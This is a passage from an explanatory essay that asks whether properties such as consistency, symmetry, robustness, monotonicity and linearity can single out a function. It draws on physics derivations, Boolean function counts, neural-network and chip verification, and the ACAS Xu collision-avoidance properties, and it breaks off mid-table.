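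But a forecaster can pass all ten checks and still make serious errors. It could invent one detailed story of the future, then assign 100% to whatever happens in the story and 0% to everything else. Its answers would never contradict each other, so it would pass every check even if the whole story were false.

Forcing a model to be consistent did not reliably make it more accurate either. Paleka's team built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, for example, the adjusted forecasts are about 0.45 and 0.55. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others. The adjustment only reconciles answers the model has already given, so it adds no information about the world.

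The link with accuracy may also be weaker outside forecasting. Paleka's team cite a 2023 study that found little or no correlation between consistency across rewordings and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to repeat it however the question is worded, so comparing its answers would not reveal the error.

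The case for consistency checks is strongest when the answers will not be available for years. Paleka's team has published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. Until then, nobody can test whether the correlation they found over a few months in 2024 also holds for long-range forecasts.

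## Why do symmetry and locality nearly fix some physical laws?

In physics, a few symmetries determine the law of motion of a free particle except for one constant, and similar conditions leave only two constants in the law of gravity. These are the best precedents for the idea that enough partial properties could replace a full specification. Consistency checks constrain a forecaster much less, since a forecaster can pass all of them and still be wrong about everything.

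### A free particle

Physicists often write a law of motion as a Lagrangian, a function L of a particle's position r, its velocity v and the time t. Adding up L along a path gives a number called the action. The particle follows a path on which tiny detours leave the action almost unchanged, so choosing L fixes how the particle moves.

In principle, L could be any function of seven numbers: three for position, three for velocity and one for time. For a particle that nothing pushes or pulls, Landau and Lifshitz gave a well-known argument that narrows the choice. *Occam's Razor as a Formal Basis for a Physical Theory* sets it out in roughly these steps:

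1. Space is the same everywhere and time is the same at every moment, so L can't depend on r or t.
2. No direction is special, so L depends only on the speed. We can write it as L(v²).
3. The same laws hold on a smoothly moving train as on the platform, which physicists call Galilean invariance. Switching to an observer with a slightly different velocity adds a small constant ε to v, so v² becomes v² + 2v·ε + ε². Ignoring the tiny ε², L changes by 2L′(v²) v·ε, where L′ is the slope of L with respect to v².
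4. This change must not affect the motion. It has no effect if it equals the rate of change of some function F(r, t), because it then adds the same amount to the action of every path between the same endpoints. That rate is ∂F/∂t + v·∇F, which contains v only to the first power.
5. So 2L′(v²) v·ε can contain v only to the first power, which requires L′ to be constant.

L is therefore a constant times v², plus a fixed number that has no effect. Physicists write the constant as half the mass m:

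L = ½mv²

Each symmetry restricts the law by a different amount. Without Galilean invariance, L could be v⁴ or any other function of v². If we dropped the requirement that all directions be equivalent, a particle could have a different mass in each direction, and describing its mass would take six constants.

The condition in step 4 has to be exactly right. *Hidden invariance of the free classical particle* shows that if we required L itself to stay the same for every observer, L would have to be constant. Every path would then have the same action, and the law would predict nothing. This slightly stricter symmetry would exclude the correct answer, as a robustness requirement does when its radius is too large.

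The argument also depends on the particle being free. If two particles interact, the same symmetries allow their potential energy to be any function of the distance d between them. A spring's energy, which varies as d², and the energy of Newtonian gravity, which varies as −1/d, both have these symmetries, so physicists need further conditions to fix the interaction.

### Gravity

Einstein's theory describes gravity through the metric, a table of numbers at each point of space and time that determines nearby distances and durations. His equation sets a quantity calculated from the metric equal to the density and flow of energy and momentum. In the early 1970s, David Lovelock proved which quantities are possible under these premises:

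- Space and time together have four dimensions.
- The quantity at a point depends only on the metric and its first and second derivatives there.
- Its definition doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.
- Its divergence is zero, which means that it has no sources or sinks. The equation needs this because energy and momentum have none either.

As *The Dynamics of Shape* (2011) states the theorem, in slightly different notation, the quantity must then be

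αg + βG

where g is the metric, G is a particular measure of curvature called the Einstein tensor, and α and β are constants. Measurements of the strength of gravity set β. The ratio α/β is the cosmological constant, which astronomers estimate from the expansion of the universe.

Navarro and Navarro (2010), in *Lovelock's theorem revisited*, explain that mathematicians already knew a simpler result, in which the second derivatives could appear only linearly. Lanczos then found a more complicated quantity that also has zero divergence, and nobody knew of any others until Lovelock listed them all. These more complicated quantities vanish in four dimensions but not in higher dimensions, so the law of gravity could contain more constants there.

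The theorem does not prove that Einstein's equation is true. *Testing General Relativity in Cosmology* (Ishak, 2018) classifies most rival theories by the premise they drop. Some add fields, higher derivatives or dimensions, and others let distant points affect each other directly. *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Einstein Field Equation* (2016) gets a different answer from different premises. It drops the limits on derivatives and dimensions, and instead requires that multiplying the metric by a constant leaves the quantity unchanged. Only multiples of G satisfy this, so the cosmological constant would have to enter the equation some other way.

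### The constants of particle physics

The Standard Model covers all known particles and forces except gravity. Its Lagrangian is a sum of terms called operators. Each operator is a product of fields and their derivatives at a single point, so distant points never interact directly. Physicists call this locality. The model also has gauge symmetry, meaning that certain transformations of the fields leave the Lagrangian unchanged even if the transformation varies from point to point.

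These two conditions still allow infinitely many operators, because we can always multiply by more fields. Physicists therefore limit an operator's dimension, measured in powers of energy. The Higgs field and a derivative each have dimension 1, and a matter field such as the electron's has dimension 3/2. The term that gives the electron its mass contains two electron fields and the Higgs field, so its dimension is 3/2 + 3/2 + 1 = 4.

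With a limit of four, the whole Lagrangian fits on a few lines. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) counts at least 18 constants in it, which experiments have to determine:

- nine masses, for six quarks and three charged particles like the electron
- four numbers that describe how the quarks mix
- three force strengths
- two numbers for the Higgs field

Neutrino masses and mixing add nine more constants. According to *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025), gauge symmetry alone would leave only the three force strengths, so most of the constants came with the Higgs field. The number of constants also depends heavily on which fields the theory includes. *Quantum Field Theory and the Electroweak Standard Model* (2018) notes that the supersymmetric version, which has more fields, has over a hundred constants and can't make unambiguous predictions.

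Physicists limit the dimension of operators because those of higher dimension should have little effect at low energies. If undiscovered heavy particles exist at an energy Λ, they should produce operators of dimension six with coefficients proportional to 1/Λ². At a lower energy E, these operators change results by roughly (E/Λ)². If E is 100 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) and Λ is 10,000 GeV, the effect is about one part in 10,000.

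A limit of four is still slightly too low, because it leaves neutrinos without mass. Grzadkowski, Iskrzyński and colleagues (2010) point out in *Dimension-Six Terms in the Standard Model Lagrangian* that the only type of dimension-five operator supplies these masses, and that this operator is needed to match observations unless the theory has extra fields. They find 59 types of operator at dimension six, and four more if protons are allowed to decay.

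Most of these types need many constants, because matter comes in three generations, such as the electron and its two heavier relatives. Alonso, Jenkins and colleagues (2013), in *Renormalization Group Evolution of the Standard Model Dimension Six Operators III*, count 2,499 constants for the 59 types. Henning, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *2, 84, 30, 993, 560, 15456, 11962, 261485, ...*, calculate how the list grows with dimension when there is only one generation:

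| Dimension | Independent operators |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 84 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 993 |
| 9 | 560 |
| 10 | 15,456 |
| 11 | 11,962 |
| 12 | 261,485 |

The 84 operators at dimension six include the four types that let protons decay, and an operator with a complex coefficient counts as two. *Efficient Hilbert Series for Effective Theories* (2020) extends the count to dimension 20, where there are about 27 billion. Symmetry and locality make the list at each dimension finite, but there are few enough coefficients to measure only when the dimension is limited.

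### Critical exponents from consistency alone

The laws so far all contain constants that someone has to measure. In the Ising model, consistency conditions almost completely determine two numbers, the exponents ν and η. The model is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Near a critical temperature T_c, the typical size of an aligned cluster grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν). At T_c in three dimensions, the correlation between two magnets a distance r apart falls as 1/r^(1+η). Real magnets of a certain kind have the same ν and η, and so do fluids at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable.

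The conformal bootstrap works out which exponents are possible without simulating any magnets. It assumes conformal symmetry, under which the statistics at T_c stay the same after any change of scale and, more generally, any transformation that preserves angles. Physicists can calculate the correlation between four points by grouping the points into pairs in different ways, and the answers must agree. This gives an equation of the form

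p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + ... = 0

where the F's are known functions and the p's are unknown but never negative. Each function depends on the scaling dimension of some quantity in the theory, a number that describes how the quantity changes with scale. If some test gives a positive value for every function that a proposed theory allows, the sum can't be zero, so the theory is impossible.

Rychkov (2025), in *Conformal bootstrap*, recalls an early example, from 2006, about four-dimensional theories. When the equation was rearranged, the functions had to add up to the constant 1, which has no curvature. At the midpoint, every function curved upwards except those for scalars (quantities without a direction) with a scaling dimension below about 3.6. Each theory therefore had to contain at least one such scalar.

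Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, applied far more powerful tests to the three-dimensional Ising model. Their main assumption is that only two scalars have a scaling dimension below 3, which means an experimenter has to adjust only two quantities, such as the temperature and the magnetic field, to reach the critical point. The table compares their exponents with those from other methods, including Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random samples, and the renormalization group, which averages over larger and larger scales. Numbers in brackets give the uncertainty in the last digits.

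| Method | η | ν | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 0.04(1) | 0.63(1) | Rychkov |
| Renormalization group | 0.0362(6) | 0.6292(5) | Rychkov |
| Monte Carlo | 0.036284(40) | 0.62998(5) | Chang and colleagues |
| Conformal bootstrap | 0.036297612(48) | 0.62997097(12) | Chang and colleagues |

These bounds have not yet been proved. Computers test individual pairs of scaling dimensions, and researchers infer the shape of the allowed region from the results. Reehorst (2026) notes in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* that an allowed area could lie undetected between the tested points, and that an earlier region did turn out to be too small. The usual calculations also check only finitely many of the infinitely many functions, approximate those functions, and round off numbers.

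Reehorst closed all of these gaps and proved that η lies between 0.011 and 0.080, and ν between about 0.565 and 0.690. The proved range for η is about 700,000 times wider than the one in the table. The theorem also needs the stronger assumption that a certain scaling dimension is at least 5.5. Chang and colleagues quote an estimate of 5.499 ± 0.017 for this dimension, which is too uncertain to show whether the assumption holds.

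No one has proved that only one theory meets the conditions. Besides the tiny region around the Ising model, the tests also allow a large region that Rychkov calls a "continent". It contains theories with a different symmetry that look like the Ising model in the correlations tested. Adding correlations of the stress tensor, which describes the flow of energy and momentum, excludes some of these theories and shrinks the continent but does not remove it.

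Using too few conditions can also produce a solution that closely matches a theory's leading numbers without being the same theory. Ghosh and Zheng (2026), in *Bootstrapping 3D Conformal Field Theories with Product Analytic Functionals*, used only one kind of correlation and examined the solution at the edge of the allowed region. It closely reproduced the leading Ising numbers but got some of the others wrong or left them out.

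### Which conditions do the work?

A small calculation shows how much each kind of condition can contribute. Suppose we want a rule for how heat spreads over a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with opposite edges joined so that every cell has four neighbours. Assume that each new temperature is a weighted sum of the current ones. We then add one condition at a time:

| Condition added | Constants left |
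|---|---|
| None | 100,000,000 |
| Each cell depends only on itself and its neighbours | 50,000 |
| Every cell follows the same rule | 5 |
| All four directions count equally | 2 |
| A uniform temperature stays the same | 1 |

The only rule left is

T_new = T + b × (sum of the four neighbours − 4T)

which is a two-dimensional version of the scheme for the heat equation in the first section. A single measurement can set b. But the assumption of a weighted sum was essential. If the new temperature could be any function of the old ones, locality and symmetry would still leave an unknown function of several temperatures. The limits on derivatives in Lovelock's theorem and on dimension in the Standard Model have a similar role.

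A symmetry also constrains a function only across inputs that it can turn into one another. Changes of place, time and the observer's velocity can turn any state of a free particle into any other, so they constrain L everywhere. Rotations turn a molecule only into rotated copies of itself, so an equivariant network can still assign any energy to each shape.

The symmetry must be exact too, because small errors compound over many steps. If turning an object by one degree could increase an output by 1%, turning it by 180 degrees could multiply the output by six. Local robustness has the same weakness, since it allows a small change at each step and covers only a short distance.

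### Weren't these conditions learned from experiment?

They were, and some of them turned out to be wrong. Galilean invariance is only approximate. *Einstein's special relativity from a space-time duality principle* (2021) notes that physicists can derive the free-particle Lagrangian of relativity in a similar way, by requiring invariance under Lorentz transformations instead. The result is

L = −mc²√(1 − v²/c²)

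where c is the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, a particle's momentum is 0.5% higher than ½mv² implies, and at 87% it is about twice as high. The original derivation contains no mistake, but one of its premises is false.

Physicists did not find the symmetry behind the bootstrap obvious either. Rychkov quotes a discussion at a 1970 conference in Kyiv, where C. N. Yang said he knew of no mathematical reason or physical insight that would conclusively lead to scale invariance at critical points. Some critical points have scale invariance but not full conformal symmetry, so researchers still have to check each case.

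Physicists therefore still need observation, but general conditions let them apply what they learned in one experiment to many others and make a false premise easier to detect. When a law has only a few constants, nobody can hide a wrong prediction by adjusting them. For example, the bootstrap and Monte Carlo simulations agree on the exponents for a class of materials that includes liquid helium, but a very precise helium experiment differs in the fourth digit. Physicists have to explain that disagreement, whereas a network with millions of adjustable weights could simply fit the new measurement.

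### What do images, loans and patients have in common with particles?

Image recognition has some symmetry and locality. A dog moved slightly within a photograph is still a dog, and convolutional networks build in locality and a shared rule by applying the same small filter at every position. But the symmetries are limited. Rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it a 9, and the symmetries connect a picture of a dog only to other views of that dog. Recognising the dog also depends on how distant parts of the picture fit together, and no known principle limits how complicated the correct function can be.

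Credit scoring has no obvious continuous symmetry. For example, doubling both an applicant's income and debts keeps their ratio the same but may change the risk. Monotonicity gives only the direction of an effect, so it allows far more functions than an exact equation would. A bank can choose a simple formula with 20 constants, but that choice doesn't constrain how borrowers behave.

Clinical prediction has the same problems, and the function itself can also change. An electron has the same mass in every laboratory, but the effect of asthma on a pneumonia patient's risk depends on how the hospital treats such patients, so an estimate from one hospital may be wrong at another.

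All three fields have plenty of data. The Lending Club dataset alone contains hundreds of thousands of loans, while the Standard Model has only 18 constants to measure. But lenders have no theorem like Lovelock's that reduces the risk of default to a formula with a few unknown constants.

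## Can a collection of properties single out the intended function?

Lovelock listed every quantity that meets his conditions, so he could tell what they left open. We can likewise ask which functions have all the properties that engineers verify in a neural network. If only one does, the properties form a determining set and can replace a full specification. If many do, someone has to supply the missing information in another form, such as correct answers for particular inputs.

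### Why constants always pass

A constant function passes every check of robustness, monotonicity and invariance, because its output never changes. The estimator that always predicts 500 hours and the network that labels every photograph "cat" are both constants, and a thousand more properties of these three kinds would not exclude them. (A stricter form of monotonicity, under which the output must rise, would exclude them.)

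Many other wrong functions also have all three properties. If the intended function g has them, so do g + 10, g/2, and g capped at 100. None of these changes reverses the order of two outputs or widens the gap between them, so no property that only compares outputs in these ways can distinguish the resulting functions from g.

Two inputs with different known correct outputs are enough to exclude every constant function. A condition that relates the output to the input can also exclude them, such as the rule that a shopping bill rises by one euro when the price of one item rises by one euro. Excluding all the other wrong functions may require many more known outputs, depending on how many functions satisfy the properties.

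### Counting the functions that remain

For small problems we can count them. Suppose a committee of five votes yes or no on a proposal. There are 32 ways to vote, and a voting rule accepts or rejects the proposal for each of them, so there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible rules. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, include two of the following properties among those we might reasonably expect of a voting rule:

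- Monotonicity: if a member switches from no to yes, the outcome never switches from accepted to rejected. Only 7,581 rules have this property.
- Symmetry: it doesn't matter who cast which vote. The outcome then depends only on the number of yes votes, from 0 to 5, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules.

Only seven rules have both properties. Each accepts the proposal when at least k members vote yes, where k runs from 0 (always accept) to 6 (never accept). Knowing that a proposal with two yes votes fails and one with three passes is then enough to single out majority rule.

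Robustness is harder to use here. If changing one vote never changed the outcome, the rule would have to be constant, because we can get from any set of votes to any other by changing one vote at a time. Majority rule is robust to one changed vote in only 12 of the 32 cases, those with zero, one, four or five yes votes, while in the other 20 a single vote can change the outcome. A robustness requirement that holds for majority rule therefore has to leave out those 20 cases, and we need to know the rule to identify them.

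The table shows how the counts grow.

| Yes/no inputs | All functions | Monotone | Ignore order | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 7,581 | 64 | 7 |
| 9 | about 10¹⁵⁴ | about 3 × 10⁴¹ | 1,024 | 11 |

Monotonicity excludes almost every function, but the number it leaves still becomes enormous. Mathematicians know the exact number only up to nine inputs.

A lending example shows why so many remain. Suppose a lender asks 20 yes/no questions, and each yes should count in the applicant's favour. Applicants can answer yes to exactly ten questions in 184,756 ways. No applicant with one of these sets of answers does at least as well on every question as an applicant with another, so a monotone rule can accept or reject each set independently, as long as it rejects everyone with fewer than ten yeses and accepts everyone with more. To single out one such rule,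 we would need to know the right decision in all 184,756 cases. This again follows from the shortage of comparable applicants in credit scoring. If swapping answers between questions never changed the decision, only 22 rules would remain, but a lender can't treat "never went bankrupt" and "has a steady job" as interchangeable.

### How many known answers would it take?

Most networks take numbers as inputs rather than yes/no answers, so there are infinitely many possible functions. Instead of counting them, we can ask how many correct outputs we would need to know to determine the intended function to within a tolerance.

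Suppose we know g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, with distance measured by the largest change in any single input. If g is 0.5 at some point, it must be between 0.4 and 0.6 at every point within 0.1 of that point. This is a strong form of robustness that holds everywhere.

Krieg and Ullrich (2026) survey such problems in *Approximation of Functions*. They consider the set of all functions that fit both the known outputs and the prior assumptions. The best guess lies in the middle of that set, and the size of the set limits how accurate any method can be.

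Let each of d inputs run from 0 to 1, and suppose we want to know g to within 0.1 everywhere. The number of known outputs follows in three steps:

1. Every point must be within 0.1 of a point where we know the output. Suppose one is further away and all the known outputs happen to be 0. At that point g could be above 0.1 or below −0.1, and no single guess is within 0.1 of both.
2. Each known point covers at most a box with sides of 0.2, whose volume is 0.2ᵈ.
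3. The whole cube has a volume of 1, so covering it takes at least 1/0.2ᵈ = 5ᵈ points. A grid with the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each input achieves exactly this number.

For two inputs, that is 25 known outputs. For ten it is 9,765,625, and for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit it is about 10⁵⁴⁸. Someone has to supply these correct answers, so a faster computer or a better verifier doesn't reduce the number. Proving that the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't reduce it either, because the calculation already assumes this of every candidate function.

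Requiring more smoothness does not solve the problem either. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) studies functions whose partial derivatives up to a chosen order are all at most 1 in size, and finds that the number of known values needed still grows faster than exponentially with the number of inputs. A much stronger assumption can avoid this explosive growth, namely that the function is a product of one-variable functions:

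f(x) = f₁(x₁) · f₂(x₂) · ... · f_d(x_d)

We then have to learn d separate curves instead of one function of d inputs.

Networks learn to recognise digits from far fewer than 10⁵⁴⁸ examples because most of the cube is meaningless noise and the intended function is much simpler than the worst function with the same Lipschitz constant. Networks can benefit from these regularities, but their makers can't put them in a specification because nobody can state exactly which images count as digits or in what sense the function is simple.

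### Verified regions rarely contain new images

The calculation suggests that small regions around known images will almost never contain a new one. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) checked this on MNIST in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. For every digit, even the two most similar images differ in at least one pixel by much more than 0.05, the largest radius for these images in the 2021 verification competition.

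A larger radius would not have helped in one of Geng and colleagues' examples. A handwritten 1 is 0.53 from its nearest training image, but another image, only 0.2 from that training image, is one the network classifies as an 8. Any region around the training image large enough to contain the handwritten 1 would also contain this mistake, so no verifier could prove the network robust there. Geng and colleagues report that such regions cover 0% of test images.

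They argue that writing a proper specification in terms of pixels is no easier than programming the classifier by hand. They therefore describe each digit by which neurons it activates in the trained network:

1. Run all the training images of one digit, such as 1, through the network, and record which ReLU neurons are active for each.
2. Keep the neurons that are active for at least 99% of these images and those that are active for at most 1%. Ignore the rest. The result is the digit's activation pattern.
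3. Ask a verifier to prove that the network gives the label 1 to every input that matches the pattern.

The region can include images that are far apart in pixel values, because it is no longer a box around one image. The proof also becomes easier, because the pattern fixes the state of many ReLUs that the verifier would otherwise have to split into cases.

The verifier Marabou proved the claim for the digit 1 over the whole range of pixel values. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, and no test image of any other digit. The 84% is for the digit 1, although the paper's abstract gives it for MNIST in general. The patterns for all ten digits together match 78% of the test images. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can match the patterns of two different digits.

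The results depend heavily on the 99% threshold. If a pattern keeps only neurons that behave the same way for every training image of a 1, it matches 1,124 test images of a 1, but also eight images of other digits. With a 90% threshold, the patterns are so specific that they match only 8% of all test images. The results on CIFAR-10 photographs are weaker. Geng and colleagues took seven images whose usual regions contained counterexamples. When they added a 90% pattern to the requirement, they could verify three at a radius of 0.12, and each proof excluded only one wrong label.

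They suggest that the pattern serves, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But the proof only connects the network's hidden neurons to its output. Suppose someone swapped the labels of all the 1s and 7s before training. The network could learn patterns that are just as clear, and a verifier could prove that every input matching the pattern for "1" gets the label "1", although those inputs would be 7s. The evidence that the pattern corresponds to real 1s comes from ordinary testing on the 959 test images.

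### A property that nearly determines a function

Linearity constrains a function far more than a Lipschitz limit does. Let the inputs be strings of n bits, and add two strings by adding the bits in each position, with 1 + 1 = 0. For example, 110 + 011 = 101. A function f that returns one bit is linear if

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for every pair of strings. Every string is a sum of strings that contain a single 1, so n known outputs determine all the others. If f(100) = 1, f(010) = 0 and f(001) = 1, then f(111) = 1 + 0 + 1 = 0. This function reports whether the first and third bits add up to an odd number. Every linear function does the same for some fixed selection of bits.

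Checking all the pairs would take too long, so Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proposed checking random ones. This is a metamorphic test with three runs. If f fails for a share ε of all pairs, it agrees with some linear function on at least 1 − ε of all inputs. O'Donnell and Tan present a proof by Bellare and colleagues, which has four steps:

1. For each selection S of bits, let c_S be the share of inputs on which f agrees with that selection's linear function, minus the share on which it disagrees. A perfect match gives 1.
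2. The squares of all the c_S add up to exactly 1.
3. The chance that f passes the test on a random pair is ½ + ½ · (sum of all c_S³).
4. If this chance is at least 1 − ε, the sum of the cubes is at least 1 − 2ε. That sum is an average of the c_S, with their squares as weights, so the largest c_S must be at least as big. This means that f disagrees with that linear function on at most a share ε of inputs.

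If the failure rate is 1%, some c_S is at least 0.98, so f agrees with a linear function on at least 99% of inputs.

The test does not reveal which of the 2ⁿ linear functions is closest to f. If we know that g is linear, n known outputs identify g, and we then need to compare it with that closest function. We can't simply look up f at the same n strings, because some of them might be among the 1% where f is wrong. O'Donnell and Tan describe how to find the linear function's value at x by choosing a random string y and computing f(y) + f(x + y). Each term is wrong with a probability of at most 1%, so the answer is right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the calculation with new random strings makes an error very unlikely.

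If 300 random pairs pass without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, however long the strings are. For strings of 784 bits, identifying g would take 784 known outputs, compared with the 10⁵⁴⁸ in the covering calculation. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if f is close to the wrong one, it agrees with g on at most 51% of them. Ten known outputs at random inputs would expose the error about 99.9% of the time.

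Linearity achieves this because it is an exact equation that links every input to every other, as the symmetries of a free particle do. Known outputs are still necessary to identify the intended function, since the function that always returns 0 is linear and passes every linearity test. The guarantee also leaves out 1% of inputs, which could be the ones that matter most, and it weights all strings equally. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) extends the theory to strings whose bits are not equally likely to be 0 or 1. In that setting, for some versions of the test, passing more often than chance shows only that the function correlates with a linear function multiplied by a low-degree polynomial.

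Monotonicity is harder to test than linearity and much less informative. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (2025) gives a lower limit on the number of runs that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of inputs. Passing the test shows only that a function is close to some monotone function. With 20 yes/no inputs, there are at least 2¹⁸⁴⁷⁵⁶ monotone functions, compared with about a million linear ones.

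Linearity is hard to use for a network mainly because we would have to know that the intended function is linear or obeys another equally strong equation. We have no reason to expect this of a function that recognises dogs or predicts who will repay a loan.

### How chip designers find missing properties

Chip designers often verify a circuit by proving a list of properties about it, and they also need to know whether the list contains enough properties. *Complete Functional Verification* (Bormann, 2009) defines a list as complete if any two circuits that satisfy every property in it and receive the same inputs must give the same outputs. This is almost the definition of a determining set. The check for completeness uses only the properties, so designers can run it without the circuit.

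Bormann breaks a circuit's behaviour into a list of operations, such as reading from memory, that follow one another from the moment the circuit resets. His program checks that some operation on the list can always come next, that the properties determine which one it is, and that each operation fixes the outputs until the next begins. Together these checks cover behaviour of any length.

In one of his examples, a memory controller follows a longer procedure when a request is for a different row of memory from the last one. The property for writing to the same row must therefore require the controller's record of the current row to stay the same. Without this requirement, two circuits could satisfy every property but respond differently to the next request.

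*A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) looks for "forgotten cases", in which the properties don't constrain some output at some moment. Bormann writes that Claessen developed essentially the same criterion independently. Both allow for outputs that designers leave open on purpose. For example, the data that a memory controller returns has to be correct only while its "ready" signal is on.

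Bormann, who developed the method at a company that sells it, reports that in several commercial projects nobody found further bugs in a module after its list had passed. *Gap-free Processor Verification by S2QED and Property Generation*, by Devarajegowda, Fadiheh and colleagues, describes writing such a list for processors as laborious and proposes to automate much of the work.

Haedicke, Große and Drechsler (2012), in *A Guiding Coverage Metric for Formal Verification*, score even an incomplete list of properties by dividing a circuit's behaviour into classes and measuring how much of it the properties determine. They tried this on a memory management unit, which handles a processor's requests to read and write data. Its developers had already written properties to verify it, but these scored only 42.3%. One output had a property of its own and still scored zero, because the property covered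 the case where the memory confirms a request but not the case where it doesn't. Calculating the score took about five to ten times as long as proving the properties.

Their score also reveals properties that depend on something undefined. One small circuit stores 16 bits and can replace one of them with a parity bit, which depends on whether the number of 1s among the others is odd or even. Three properties seemed to cover everything the circuit could do, and an earlier method found no gap. But one of them required the circuit to store its internal parity signal, and no property determined what that signal should be. Haedicke and colleagues therefore scored the list at 50%. Adding a property for odd parity and then one for even parity raised the score to 75% and then 100%.

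Under the same rule, the activation patterns of Geng and colleagues would contribute nothing, because each pattern refers to internal neurons and no property determines which images should activate those neurons.

### Looking for wrong functions that pass

Mutants, which are faulty copies of a program like those in Liu's experiment, can also reveal gaps in a list of properties. Braquehais (2017), in *Tools for Discovery, Refinement and Generalization of Functional Properties by Enumerative Testing*, presents FitSpec, a tool that makes mutants by changing a working function's output for a few inputs. It then tests each mutant against every property. If a mutant passes all the tests, the list may be missing a property.

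The simplest example is the logical operation "not", which turns true into false and false into true. There are only four functions from one true/false value to another. The property

not(not p) = p

leaves two of them: "not" itself and the function that returns its input unchanged. Adding one known output, that "not true" is false, leaves only "not".

Braquehais started with five properties for sorting a list: the result must be in order, have the same length as the input, contain every input value, contain no others, and start with the smallest value. Of 4,000 mutants, three passed. The smallest turned [0, 0, 1] into [0, 1, 1], which is in order and has the right length and values but the wrong number of 0s and 1s. Requiring each value to appear as often as in the input removed the error. That requirement and the one about order are enough to define sorting.

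FitSpec can also report that a list is complete when it isn't. For a function that merges two heaps (a way of storing items so that the smallest is easy to find), it judged this property sufficient on its own:

merge(a, merge(b, c)) = merge(b, merge(a, c))

A merge function that always returns an empty heap also satisfies it. FitSpec's mutants differ from the correct function for only a few inputs, so it missed this constant function, which is wrong for almost every input. FitSpec also accepted a property of sorting that holds even for a function that adds an extra item to the end of every list.

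Networks are prone to consistent errors of this kind. FitSpec also needs a correct function to alter, and for most networks nobody has one.

### What could we measure for a network?

We could adapt the hardware criterion by looking for two functions that have all the required properties and match all the known answers, but differ on some other input. The gap between the highest and lowest outputs that such functions can give for an input measures how much the specification leaves undetermined there.

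This is easy to calculate with a Lipschitz limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the nearest input with a known output is 0.3 away and has an output of 0.5. The output can then be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, a gap of 0.6, unless another known output narrows the range. An engineer could score the specification before training a network by calculating the gap for a large set of held-out inputs and reporting the share for which it is within the tolerance.

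Many of the specifications in earlier sections would probably score very low. The share would be close to zero for robustness around MNIST digits at a radius of 0.05, because the regions contain almost no new images. Monotonicity in credit scoring would help only with the few applicants who are comparable to known ones. For the Collins estimator, only the if-then ranges would narrow the gap, and only for the sensor readings they cover.

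For more complicated combinations of properties, calculating the gap exactly may be infeasible. An engineer could instead train a second network that satisfies the same properties and matches the same known answers, but whose outputs otherwise differ from the first network's as much as possible. A large difference would reveal a gap. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence that there is no gap, because the training might have missed it.

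Mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of a network, could also help test whether a collection of properties singles out the intended function. The fine-tuned interatomic potential that overheated a sulfur crystal was in effect a mutant that passed every symmetry test. FitSpec's mistakes suggest including mutants that are wrong everywhere, such as a network with a constant output, one that doubles every output, or one with two labels swapped.

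Whichever method they chose, engineers would still have to decide which inputs the specification must cover. A chip designer can do this by leaving an output unspecified whenever a certain signal is off. The makers of a digit classifier don't care how it labels random noise, but to exclude noise from the specification they would have to define which images contain a digit. Scoring the specification on held-out images avoids that definition, but the score applies only to images like those.

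## What did property checking miss in a collision-avoidance network?

A collision-avoidance network is a good test of a collection of properties because its purpose, keeping aircraft from colliding, is easy to state and check. The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, are the most widely used benchmark for neural network verifiers. Researchers began proving properties of these networks in 2017. In 2022, two researchers checked whether a drone that followed the networks' advice would avoid other aircraft.

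### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of systems designed to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, chooses one of five advisories every second: no turn ("clear of conflict"), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

The designers calculated a score for each advisory in 120 million situations. A situation consists of the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), both speeds, the time until the two are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. The resulting table contains 600 million scores and takes up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers.

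Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space. A single large network took 50 times as long as the table to give an advisory, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine times to equal altitude. In 10 million simulated encounters, about 1.45 in every 10,000 ended in a near collision with the final networks, compared with 1.47 with the table.

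### What the ten properties cover

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties and tried to prove them with an early verifier, because simulations can miss rare failures. The table lists five of the properties.

| Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Failed on 35 networks, proved on 1 |
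| Intruder just ahead and approaching | The network advises a turn | Proved on all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | The network advises a strong right turn | Proved on the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation | The network never advises a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | The network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed on the 1 network tested |

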